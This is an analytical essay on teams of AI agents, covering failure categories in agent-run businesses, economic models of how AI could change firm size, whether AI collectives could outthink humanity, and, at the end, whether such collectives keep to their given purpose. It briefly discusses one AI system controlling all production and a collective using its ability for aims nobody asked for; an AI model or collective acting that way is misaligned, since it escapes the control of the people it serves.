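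Specification failures made up a little over 40% of the total, and weak checking less than a quarter. Most of the runs used models like GPT-4o, which are now very old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The categories are still useful for sorting failures in the newer trials.

Misalignment between agents has probably shrunk the most. Anthropic used firmer instructions to stop the shop agents' all-night conversations, and developers have since begun training models to work in teams. The Agensh agents organised themselves without a manager, which would have been hard to imagine at HurumoAI a year earlier. The jobs were very different, though, and the coding agents had software tests to keep them on track.

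Specification failures have mostly changed form rather than disappeared. Newer models can follow longer instructions, but an agent that runs a business for months produces far more history than it can read at once. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the shop's policy, which it had written and then forgotten. Before the reminder, Luna had let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning.

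Checking has improved in at least one way, as agents now seem harder to fool. In 2025, an Anthropic employee convinced Claudius without any evidence that an entire part of the company had voted for a particular name for the CEO. In 2026, a Fortune editor sent Vendo a forged letter on hotel notepaper, and it refused the request. These are only two anecdotes, but they fit what one would expect from better models. How well the work itself can be checked depends much more on the job. The Bun agents had thousands of lines of tests, but the café's software gave Mona no way to learn that an empty display case was worse than a few stale buns.

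Some of the most expensive mistakes don't fit into any of the taxonomy's three groups, which describe how teams fail at a task they've been given. A shop can do every task correctly and still sell things that few people want. Petersson told Fortune that AI could take over a company like Walmart in perhaps two years and health care in five, and that the main obstacles are regulation and the unpredictable physical world, not intelligence. The café had permits and human baristas, so those obstacles don't explain why it has so few customers.

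## What limits the size of a firm, and would AIs escape those limits?

If a company builds an AI collective that can run one shop well, it can copy the software and open a thousand more. The company might then take over its wholesalers, its delivery firms and its bank. Human companies stop growing long before that point, and economists have offered several explanations. Some depend on the workers being human, while others would apply to any group that has to share information.

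### Why doesn't one firm do everything?

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that prices are a very incomplete explanation of how the economy is coordinated. Inside a company, people change jobs because a manager tells them to. Economists in the 1930s usually described the economy as coordinated by prices, which people use to decide what to produce and what to use less of. That account didn't explain why companies pay managers to coordinate work if prices can do it well.

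Coase's explanation is that using markets is costly. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate a contract and try to cover everything that could go wrong. The bicycle maker could hire a different welder every morning, but it's cheaper to employ one and tell her what to do. *The Nature of the Firm*, a blog post that borrows Coase's title, describes starting a firm as a bet that directing the work will cost the founder less than using the market.

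Management also has a cost, and Coase thought this cost rises as a firm grows because overstretched managers make worse decisions. A firm should therefore expand until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying from outside. AI could change either of these costs.

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central management is hard because much of the knowledge an economy runs on is local and temporary, such as which ship is leaving half empty. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users all over the world use less of it without knowing why. A central planner would have to learn all those users' circumstances and work out who could best do without. The Stockholm café had this problem on a tiny scale, because the agent that ordered the food couldn't see the lunch customers leave, as a barista could.

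In 1967, Oliver Williamson modeled what happens when instructions pass through many layers of managers. Suppose each manager directs ten people, and only 90% of the work at each level serves what the level above wanted. With four levels below the top, the firm has 10,000 people at the bottom, and 66% of their work (0.9⁴) serves the original purpose. With six levels, it has a million people at the bottom, and the share falls to 53%. The larger firm still produces more, but at a higher cost per unit.

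A firm can avoid layers by letting everyone talk to everyone, but Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why this fails. Among n people there are n(n−1)/2 possible communication channels, so 50 programmers have 1,225 and 100 have 4,950. New people also need training from people who already know the project, so Brooks concluded that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Companies mostly use layers to avoid these problems and accept some of the losses Williamson described.

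Hierarchies also save on expensive knowledge, according to a theory Luis Garicano published in 2000. Suppose 100 support workers each get 20 questions a day and can answer 95% of them. They pass the remaining 100 questions to a few specialists, so the firm doesn't have to train every worker to answer the one hard question they each get a day. This works only while the specialists have time to answer the questions passed to them.

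### Workers that you can copy

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer scientist Wei Dai (2019) argued that advanced AI would remove much of what limits the size of companies. Large firms have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales. But people want different things from their employers and from each other, so companies have to monitor staff, audit accounts and put up with office politics, and the costs of doing so grow faster than the number of people. He expected nearly all of these costs to disappear if all the workers were AIs that shared the CEO's aims.

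He couldn't see why the most efficient economy wouldn't then have copies of one AI controlling everything. He also thought some countries might nationalise all their productive resources and put them under one such system to outcompete countries that didn't.

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* emphasizes skill more than motives. Training an excellent engineer is slow and expensive, and you only get one. If training an AI engineer cost $100 million and the company ran a million copies, the training would cost $100 per copy. It would then make sense to give each copy several PhDs' worth of knowledge and a detailed understanding of all the company's systems. The company could also copy a team that had worked well together and give each copy of the team a different project.

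Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive. The copies would review every code change and handle every negotiation according to one plan. A central version would learn from what the copies saw, and they could communicate by exchanging their internal representations instead of written messages. In Williamson's terms, this would reduce both the number of levels and the loss of intention at each. If 99% of the intention survived at each of six levels, a firm of a million workers would lose only 6% of it. If one manager could direct 1,000 workers, two levels would be enough for a firm that size.

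The essay also discusses the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why the descendants of one superb company from 50 years ago don't run everything today. He answers that a company can't reproduce itself because it consists of people. When it opens a new branch, it has to hire strangers and hope they pick up its habits. A company made of software could copy its habits too, so good ways of organising work might spread much faster than they do now.

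### What copying leaves in place

Dai's argument covers coordination problems that come from differences in values. But two workers with identical aims can still misunderstand each other or fail to mention something important. The agents that Zarov and colleagues trained shared one reward, and teams of nine still spent 30% of their time coordinating. A shared reward isn't quite the same as shared values, and better models may need less time to coordinate. Still, much of the difficulty of coordinating seems unrelated to differences in values.

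Limited context is one source of it. Patel puts Google's workforce at 200,000 employees. If each became an agent and wrote a daily report of 500 tokens, each day's reports would total 100 million tokens, or 100 times the context window of GPT-5.6 Sol. To fit them all into one window, the company would have to cut each report to five tokens, or about four words.

The central model could have 100 copies read a million tokens each. But those copies would have to decide what to pass on, and the copy at the top would have to decide which reports to act on, so the company would have middle managers again. They would be very capable and have no careers to protect, but they could still leave out something important. Patel suggests that the central model could instead absorb the copies' experience into its weights. That would avoid the limit of the context window, but something would still have to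 choose which of the day's events were worth learning and what to do when two copies drew opposite conclusions.

A footnote in the essay also gives some reason to doubt the value of exchanging everything. Fitting an idea into a limited number of words makes the sender work out what matters, so a narrow channel may sometimes be useful.

Copies also stop being identical as soon as they do different work. After a week, the copy in Stockholm knows which supplier delivers late, and the copy in San Francisco doesn't. Hayek's argument is weaker than it was in 1945, because a firm can now record every sale and delivery within seconds and have an AI look through the records. A collective could use far more of this information than any human head office, but it would still miss whatever went unrecorded, such as the lunch customers the café lost.

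Garicano's reason for hierarchy also partly applies to AIs. Passing a question to an identical copy adds no expertise, but a large model costs more to run than a small one, and long thinking costs more than a quick answer. A firm could therefore have small models do the routine work and pass on whatever they can't handle, though they would have to recognise which problems are too hard for them. Patel expects something like this at the top of the firm, and thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on its AI chief executive's thinking.

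A copied manager also brings the same misjudgements to every branch. When separate shops have separate owners, only some will stock the wrong things, and everyone can learn from the difference in their profits. Patel accepts part of this. He thinks that planning inside a firm can beat the market for a while, but that a firm still needs profits and losses to judge its plans, and a very large one risks losing that feedback. So he doesn't consider a single all-encompassing firm inevitable.

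### A formula for the best size

Imas and colleagues put several of these forces into a mathematical model of firms that employ humans, AIs or both. Their illustrative version says that a firm with m members produces

output per member = L × exp(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1).

L is the members' competence. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. φ sets how large that gain gets. The last term combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the loss from dividing one's attention among them. It depends on c, the members' average ability to coordinate, and shrinks as the firm grows when c is below 1.

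At the best size, the derivative of the logarithm with respect to m is zero, so φ/(1+m)² = (1−c)/(1+m), and the best size is φ/(1−c) − 1. The table uses φ = 7/4, as in their example, and its last column shows the output per member at the best size when L is 1.

| Coordination c | Best size | Output per member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 5.8 |

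L doesn't appear in the formula for the best size, so if every member becomes twice as competent, the firm produces twice as much but its best size stays the same. A larger firm becomes worthwhile only if coordination improves.

Raising c from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the best firm five times as large, but each member produces only 18% more. Even at 0.99, a firm of 34 would produce about 98% as much per member as a firm of 174. So a small disadvantage of being big that the formula leaves out, such as legal trouble, could keep firms far below their "best" size.

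### Weak specialists and strong generalists

In the model, a team of people can also beat an AI that is better than any one of them. Suppose each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer the reverse. The firm needs both skills, so Imas and colleagues define competence as the harmonic mean of the members' average skills, which is low when either average is low. One coder alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5.

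An AI that scores 4 on both has more than twice the competence of any of these people. But a thousand copies still average 4 on each, so with equal coordination the mixed human team produces 25% more per member. The AI firm might still outcompete the human one if its copies are cheap enough.

Imas and colleagues then add two coordinators, who score 0.97 at coordination, against 0.75 for everyone else, but only 1 at each task. They would rank last on a test of individual skill. Yet when one joins each of the two six-person teams, total output rises from 165 to 182, and the coordinators earn more than three times what they could make alone. Benchmarks that give a task to one model would not detect this talent in an AI.

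### Past the threshold

When c is above 1, output per member keeps rising with size, so a bigger firm can always undercut a smaller one. Imas and colleagues call such AIs "supercooperative". They prove that, as a market gets very large, a supercooperative AI concentrates nearly all production in firms about as large as the market. If c is below 1, each firm's share shrinks towards zero.

A giant firm is efficient only if it can sell what it makes, so it needs a large market. In the paper's example, one market buys any amount at a steady price, and a niche market buys at most 200 units. The giant takes over the large market, while human and mixed firms survive in the niche. As coordination improves further, the giant can shrink, because fewer agents can produce everything customers want.

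Growth can also reinforce itself before the threshold. If AIs coordinate better than people, a growing firm has a reason to replace people with AIs, which raises its average coordination and makes further growth worthwhile. If people still coordinate better, replacing them lowers the average and can hold the firm back.

A larger firm has only a small advantage when c is just above 1. At c = 1.02, a firm of a million agents would produce only about 15% more per agent than a firm of a thousand. Imas and colleagues say that regulation, limited capacity, rigid supply contracts and competition between AI providers would probably prevent a single firm from taking over. It seems these could easily outweigh a 15% advantage.

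### Which results depend on the formulas?

Imas and colleagues call their illustrative specification "a little 'ad hoc'" and stress that their scenarios aren't forecasts. The sizes in the table come from the chosen formula and from φ, which nobody measured. By the same formula, a company whose best size is 100,000 people would need c = 0.99998, which is very close to supercooperation. It is far more likely that the formula leaves out much of what makes real companies big than that the staff of every large company cooperate this well. Brands, patents and expensive factories all favour size, and departments let people work together without constantly talking to everyone.

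The result that competence doesn't affect firm size depends on competence multiplying output by the same factor in a firm of any size. That may not be true of language models. A model that reasons better probably also writes clearer instructions and notices more conflicts between reports, and Noam Brown credits general improvements in models for most of the recent progress in getting them to work together. If competence and coordination improve together, better models would make larger firms worthwhile.

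The advantage of complementary teams depends on less precise assumptions, but it only holds if the skills can't replace each other. With an ordinary average instead of the harmonic mean, a coder alone would have a competence of 5, and hiring writers would add nothing. The model also allows only one type of AI. In practice, a firm could train one AI to code and another to write, and get the same benefit as the human team.

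The threshold is the most general result, because Imas and colleagues prove it for a broad class of production technologies. But their proof assumes that output eventually follows a power of firm size, however big the firm gets. If the gains from adding agents level off instead, as the logistic curve for MacNet suggests, output per agent must eventually fall, and every firm still faces a limit on its size.

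In this formula, c is also the exponent that output approaches in very large firms. With φ = 7/4, Ord's measured exponents of 0.48 to 0.68 would give a best size of about two to four agents. Those exponents don't account for speed, the main reason for running larger teams. By these measurements, today's agents are well below the threshold, whatever the right value of φ.

### If contracts get cheaper too

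So far, AI has mostly lowered the cost of managing things inside a firm. But Coase compared that cost with the cost of using a market, which AI could also lower. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents might very cheaply learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor whether people keep to them. They expect this to change which things firms make themselves and which they buy.

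They don't predict smaller firms, but firms could shrink as a result. Today the bicycle maker might employ its own translator because finding a good one for each job is a nuisance. If its agent could get quotes from 200 translators in a minute, check samples of their work and agree on terms, the company might stop employing one. If every company did this for most of its work, the economy could consist of many small firms and single agents that trade constantly.

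If negotiating took little time or effort, people would also bargain differently. A human buyer gets tired and settles, but an agent can negotiate with many sellers at once and keep going for months. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts bargaining in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027.

However, lowering transaction costs for each participant can raise them for everybody. If agents make it effortless to apply for a job, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person. Sellers may respond to smarter buyers by making their prices harder to compare. One owner could also pretend to be thousands of independent traders, so markets would need better ways to check who is behind an agent. Shahidi and colleagues note that the internet mostly didn't eliminate price differences for the same product, though many economists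 once expected it to.

Conflicts of interest also remain. An agent that works for the translator will try to get a high price, and it may exaggerate how good the translations are. Cheap contracts reduce the damage, but they don't give the two sides the same goal. Dai's argument is strongest here, since copies with one owner wouldn't need a contract. Hayek's argument favours the market, because outside suppliers know things about their own work that head office doesn't. I think it is hard to say which effect will be larger, and the answer could easily differ between industries. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, also treat the structure of future firms as an open question.

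### Startups built around AI

The early evidence is about startups with human employees. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) studied companies from the startup programme Y Combinator and other venture-backed US startups, most founded in the early 2020s. They found that "AI-native" firms, which build their business around AI, were 25% smaller than other startups of the same age in the same industry. Their shares of managers and of entry-level staff were each about 15% lower, and their hierarchies were flatter. Investors valued them about as highly as the larger firms.

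HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the average AI startup from Y Combinator had about 13 workers, nearly 70% fewer than the 42 at the average non-AI startup. Most of that gap disappears after adjusting for industry and age. In the larger sample of venture-backed firms, the remaining difference was only 12%.

The smaller teams seem to come from building AI into the product rather than from employees using AI to work faster. AI-native firms mentioned tools like Cursor and GitHub Copilot in job adverts 2.6 times as often as other firms, but this didn't predict a smaller staff after the researchers allowed for other differences, whereas building AI into the product did. At FazeShift, one of their examples, the software does most of the work, so ten people can provide an invoicing and collections service that would normally take a much larger staff.

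Kim and Koning caution that these are correlations. Founders who want a small company may also be more likely to choose AI products. Equal valuations aren't evidence of equal output, since investors in those years were paying for what they hoped AI companies would become. The companies in the study also started before agents could work unsupervised for hours, so the results are weak evidence about firms in which agents do most of the jobs.

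Better ways of organising AI evidently don't spread by themselves yet, even though companies can all buy the same models. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised around AI. The startups that received it found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, mostly in product development and strategy.

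Small startups fit both of the futures described here. They could be early members of an economy of small firms that buy whatever they need. But many of them buy their AI from the same few model companies, which are getting bigger. A firm's size also depends on what one counts. A firm with ten employees and 5,000 agents is small in Kim and Koning's data, though it may have more work to coordinate than an all-human company with 1,000 staff. Imas and colleagues recommend that researchers count the computing power a firm rents for its agents as well as its employees.

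## Could a collective of AIs match or exceed the intelligence of humanity?

If AI collectives escaped the limits on firms, one organisation could usefully run as many agents as its computers could hold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known description of where that could lead in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work by itself for weeks. Its developer runs millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and they can work separately or collaborate as people do. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he put the number of geniuses at 50 million.

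Genewein and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, require much less of each member. By AGI they mean a system about as good as the median person at most intellectual tasks. They list collectives as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with bigger models, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that speeds up AI research. Even if individual models stopped improving near human level, companies could still run more of them every year, and the group might become superhuman even if no member were a genius. They don't claim to know how many kinds of task this would work for, and they call it an open question how much a group gains when all its members are copies of one model.

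Richard Ngo uses the term "collective AGI" for many AGIs working together. In *AGIs as collectives*, he points out that developers may face a trade-off in training between making each AI more intelligent and running more copies so that the AIs learn to cooperate on a larger scale. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would need highly intelligent AIs that also cooperate on a large scale.

None of these claims is quite about matching humanity. Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent if it reliably outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and did so perhaps ten times faster. That many experts would make up a research field or a large corporation. They may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem. A system could meet this standard and still fall well short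 of eight billion people with no deadline, or of Bostrom's collective superintelligence, which has to outperform them by a wide margin.

### How many copies could run?

Companies can run so many copies because training a model takes far more computation than using it once. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, and generating a token takes two. The computation used to train a model on some amount of text is therefore enough to generate about three times as much text.

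Suppose a company trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same computers could write 60 trillion tokens, or about 7 million per second. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents each averaged 41 tokens per second, and at that speed the computers could run about 170,000 agents at once.

A person speaks at a little over three tokens per second, so each agent produces words about 12 times as fast. It also works 168 hours a week instead of 40. Measured in words, each agent does the work of about 50 people, and all the agents together do the work of roughly nine million. The world had just under nine million full-time-equivalent researchers, according to UNESCO's 2021 science report.

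This comparison is crude, since researchers don't talk all day and many of an agent's words are useless. Computers also tend to be less efficient at generating tokens than at training models. But by this calculation, a population of agents comparable to the world's researchers doesn't require an absurd amount of hardware.

The AI population could also grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth in computation per dollar (1.5-fold), hardware spending (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (threefold) to get about 11-fold growth per year, which they round down to tenfold. At that rate, each agent running today could be replaced by 10 billion agents in ten years, which is more than the number of people alive. They also cite an estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that AI populations could grow 25-fold per year.

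Spending can't keep growing like that forever. Without that growth, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

These figures are based on the model staying the same. If better models need much more computation per token, or AI companies use most of their computers for experiments, there will be fewer copies. Computation used to run a model that needs ten times as much per token can't also be used to run ten times as many copies.

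### What makes humanity more capable than a person?

In 1861, the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills starved beside a creek in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. The local people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers later gathered and ate nardoo themselves but apparently prepared it improperly, which can make it harmful. They were intelligent adults, but nobody can work out a whole way of life in a few months. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses cases like this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to argue that people owe most of their abilities to *cumulative culture*, the skills and knowledge that each generation learns from the last and improves a little.

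Henrich had published a simple mathematical model of this process in 2004. In a group of N people, everyone tries to copy the most skilful member. Most copies are worse than the original, and α measures the typical loss. But the results vary, by an amount β, and occasionally someone does better than the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by

β(ln N + 0.577) − α.

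A large group gets better at a skill because someone in it usually improves on the best technique, while a small group may lose skills faster than it gains them. Henrich thought this explained why Tasmanians seem to have lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, though other researchers dispute both the evidence and the explanation.

AI models have a big advantage in this formula because copying a file loses nothing, so α is close to zero. A developer can copy an agent's memory along with the model. But copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so β may be small, and adding members only weakly compensates for that. With α at zero, a million members improve only 1.9 times as fast as a thousand, so a million copies with half the variety of a thousand people would improve slightly more slowly than those people. Nobody has measured α or β for AI agents,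 so this example only illustrates why variety could matter more than numbers.

Besides culture, humanity has a division of labour that an individual lacks. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with all the right textbooks. People also trade, criticise one another's theories and run experiments. The table compares these advantages with what copies of one model would have.

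| What humanity relies on | What copies of one model have | What they lack or would have to build |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from earlier generations | Most published knowledge and exact copies of one another's notes | A reliable way to turn new findings into skills |
| Specialists | Instructions that direct each copy to one job | Training that gives copies different expertise |
| Markets | Quick bargaining and bookkeeping | Separate budgets and real costs behind the prices |
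| Scientific criticism | Any number of reviewers | Reviewers with different blind spots |
| Experiments | Control of equipment through a computer | Laboratories, materials and time |

Developers could supply much of the right-hand column. For instance, they can train the next model on the best work of the current one. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way, by playing against itself and training on the results. But the result of a game shows which side did better, and it is much harder to determine which of a million essays on economic policy should go into the next model's training data. Genewein and colleagues also warn that an agent can't always learn to make decisions from a record of what another agent saw and did.

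Specialisation can create a feedback loop in which it saves resources, and the saved resources support more members and more specialisation. This has worked well for people but has probably done less for AI so far, because today's AI specialists are often copies of one model.

The relevant question is how fast an AI collective could add to what people already know, since it doesn't have to repeat human history.

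### Ten thousand average physicists

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument against calling corporations superintelligences is also the main case against creating one just by adding more minds. He accepts that companies are superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner. But if Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it wouldn't have played far above the level of its strongest player. Hiring more people adds more thinking of the kind they can already do, but it doesn't produce a bigger brain, in which everything relevant to a problem can interact at once.

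AISafety.info, a project that writes introductions to AI safety, similarly says that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably fail where Einstein succeeded.

Chess provides a good counterexample to Yudkowsky's view, although Kasparov's game against 50,000 voters seems to support it. The voters depended on a few strong players, and adding another million beginners would not have helped. The counterexample is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. It used fixed rules to score up to 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes. If a person could apply the rules to one position in ten seconds, 100 million people could score 36 billion positions in an hour. They could then combine the scores by assuming that each side picks its best move. Together they would play at the level of a world champion, even if none of them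 were good at chess.

Many weak chess players can together play like a master if somebody organises them well enough. A commenter on the AISafety.info article argues more generally that enough human-level minds, suitably organised, could emulate a greater one. But Deep Blue's programmers, who understood both chess and computer search very well, had to write its procedure first. Yudkowsky's workers, who had to invent calculus in a day, faced the same difficulty.

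Collectives are better suited to proving theorems than to playing chess. Once a program has checked an agent's proof of a small result, every other agent can rely on that result, and no later mistake can undo it. In chess, one bad move can lose a winning position. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. If agents can read and extend these proofs, they have something like a culture that accumulates knowledge without accumulating errors.

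But a checker can confirm that a step is correct without showing whether it helps solve the problem, and some problems need a new concept rather than a longer chain of known ones. Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, thinks current AI may face an "abstraction barrier" because it learns its concepts from people. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, all of it reflecting the science before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity.

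That is probably true, but no human from that time could have done it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries, better telescopes and a lot of new mathematics. A fairer test would give a large collective of such models laboratories and comparable working time. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a collective could become superintelligent even if none of its members gets past the barrier. But if the barrier is that members can't form new concepts, Yudkowsky's argument applies, and it isn't clear where the collective would get them.

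The answer also depends on how capable the members are. Ten thousand average physicists might not find general relativity, but Amodei is talking about copies of a genius. Yudkowsky was writing about human companies, and he lists perfectly coordinated copies and much faster thinking among the advantages an AI could have over them. His argument is therefore compatible with a collective that exceeds humanity. It implies that much of the collective's ability would come from the quality of the model, which fits Noam Brown's view that teamwork deserved less than a tenth of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result.

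### A thousand times as many researchers

Even if more researchers always help, they may not help much. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that has to happen in order limits how much faster extra workers can make it. If a share s of the work is strictly sequential and N workers divide the rest perfectly, the job gets faster by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

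If 5% of the work is sequential, the speed-up can never exceed 20, however many workers there are.

Researchers also duplicate one another's work and compete for the same ideas, so economists often assume that a field's output grows more slowly than its workforce. In one simple version, output grows as the square root of the number of researchers.

| Workers | Speed-up of one project with 5% sequential work | Output of a field under the square-root rule |
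|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 17 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 20 | 1,000 |

The first rule limits how soon one project can finish, and the second limits how much a whole field produces. A million agents can't finish one project more than 20 times faster, but they can start thousands of other projects.

The limit also depends on what the sequential part consists of. If that part is thinking, and each agent thinks 50 times as fast as a person, the limit rises from 20 to 1,000, but it stays at 20 if that part is waiting for cells to grow.

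The economist Charles Jones included both duplication and the growing difficulty of research in a model of economic growth in 1995. A common way to write it is

growth rate of knowledge = δ × L^λ / A^β,

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of knowledge and δ is a constant. λ is 1 if twice as many researchers do twice as much, and 0.5 under the square-root rule. β measures how quickly research gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

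If the workforce L suddenly grows 1,000-fold and λ is 0.5, progress becomes about 32 times as fast. But the growth rate falls again as the easier discoveries run out, unless the workforce keeps growing.

According to a study by Bloom, Jones and others that Genewein and colleagues cite, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that an AI company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours if it took computers away from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones. At their tenfold yearly growth, the same budget would pay for that increase after about 15 months.

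The square-root rule is based on people, and λ could be different for AI. It could be higher, because a field that hires more people eventually has to take weaker ones, while every copy of an AI is as good as the first. It could also be lower, because copies are more likely to try the same ideas. Ord's exponents for teams of agents range from 0.48 to 0.68, which includes the square-root rule's 0.5, but nobody has measured the exponent for research that lasts years.

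### Research that makes more researchers

AI research is a special case because its results can increase the number of researchers. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed to run an agent, the same computers can run twice as many agents, which can then look for the next improvement.

In Jones's formula, L now grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last. If it is smaller, each takes longer. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months:

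- With β at 0.25, each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before. Ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, take 2.6 years.
- With β at 1, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, and ten of them take 37 years.

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) did this with data from several areas of computing and concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the ratio above 1. In that case, fully automated AI research could accelerate without new hardware and might produce far better systems within months.

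However, the number of researchers is an imperfect measure of research effort, because researchers also had far more computing power for experiments each year. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, the estimate overstates people's contribution, and a larger collective with a fixed number of computers would make slower progress than the formula implies.

Eth and Davidson recognise that fixed computing power would limit how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new model can take months. They think more efficient algorithms could speed up both, which is plausible because this has happened before. Davidson and Houlden's more detailed model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also accounts for diminishing returns to parallel labour and limits on how far software can improve. But the two papers aren't independent evidence,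 because both rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge.

### What more thinking can't replace

Amodei doesn't expect his country of geniuses to transform the world in days. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task. Researchers with no data may gain little from more thinking, just as an air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots. For example, particle physicists already have plenty of theories but can't choose between them without results from a bigger accelerator.

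Biology has this problem in a different form. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and researchers often can't plan the next experiment until they know the result of the last one. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them spent waiting for experiments and patients. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave those six years. To finish sooner, researchers would have to learn the same thing with less waiting.

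Amodei thinks this is often possible, at least in the long run. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He also estimates that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. His best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind it, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money.

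Somebody could have found CRISPR sooner, but in 1990 it was one of a great many curiosities, and most of the others presumably led nowhere. A large AI collective could follow up far more of them, but it would still need laboratories to find out which ones work. Under the square-root rule, making ten times as many discoveries would also take 100 times as many researchers, along with enough equipment to keep them busy. This seems more feasible if the researchers are software, though the equipment may be harder to supply.

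Other delays come from people. Clinical trials need volunteers and approval, and patients have to agree to take the medicine. Amodei expects AI to reduce some of these delays, for example by improving trials, but not to remove them all. Some systems, such as the weather, are also too chaotic to predict far ahead, no matter how many AIs work on the problem.

### What should each side expect to see?

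If adding members can make up for what each one lacks, large collectives of old models should eventually do things that only newer models can do alone. Researchers could test this by giving a million copies of a model from 2024 a problem that a single agent solved in 2026, with no hints about the method. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, this test will soon be affordable. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, the collective would often fail unless the problem can be divided into parts that the old model can already handle. Breakthroughs would also tend to follow the release of better models, even when companies keep adding agents between releases.

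Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested the harder test of whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity. He said in 2025 that the answer was clearly no. Nobody seems to have tried this with a large collective. It would be difficult to do properly, because far less text survives from before 1905 than developers normally use for training, and any later text included by mistake could reveal the answer.

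If Eth and Davidson are right about AI research, the time needed to double the efficiency of AI software should get shorter once agents do nearly all the work, even at a company that adds no computers. If experiments are the main limit, the company will have more good ideas than it can test, and more agents will mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

In biology, Amodei should expect several discoveries as important as CRISPR in a typical year, some of them from experiments that people could have done decades ago. Someone who thinks the outside world limits the pace of progress should expect the number of promising drug candidates to rise much faster than the number of approvals. Drug candidates are likely to increase first in either case, because trials take years, so we won't be able to tell from early figures which view is right.

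## Does a collective of AIs keep to the purpose it was given?

A collective that could do the work of a whole research field would be dangerous if it used that ability for something nobody had asked for. Developers can train a model to follow instructions and respect limits, but a group of such models can go wrong even when every member behaves reasonably, partly for purely logical reasons.

### Three sensible advisers

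Suppose the bicycle maker asks three agents whether to launch a new cargo bike. They all accept that the company should launch it if enough people want it and the factory can build it cheaply enough, and not otherwise.

| | Enough demand? | Cheap enough to build? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

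Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other, because the group has decided both that the bike meets the two conditions and that the company shouldn't launch it.

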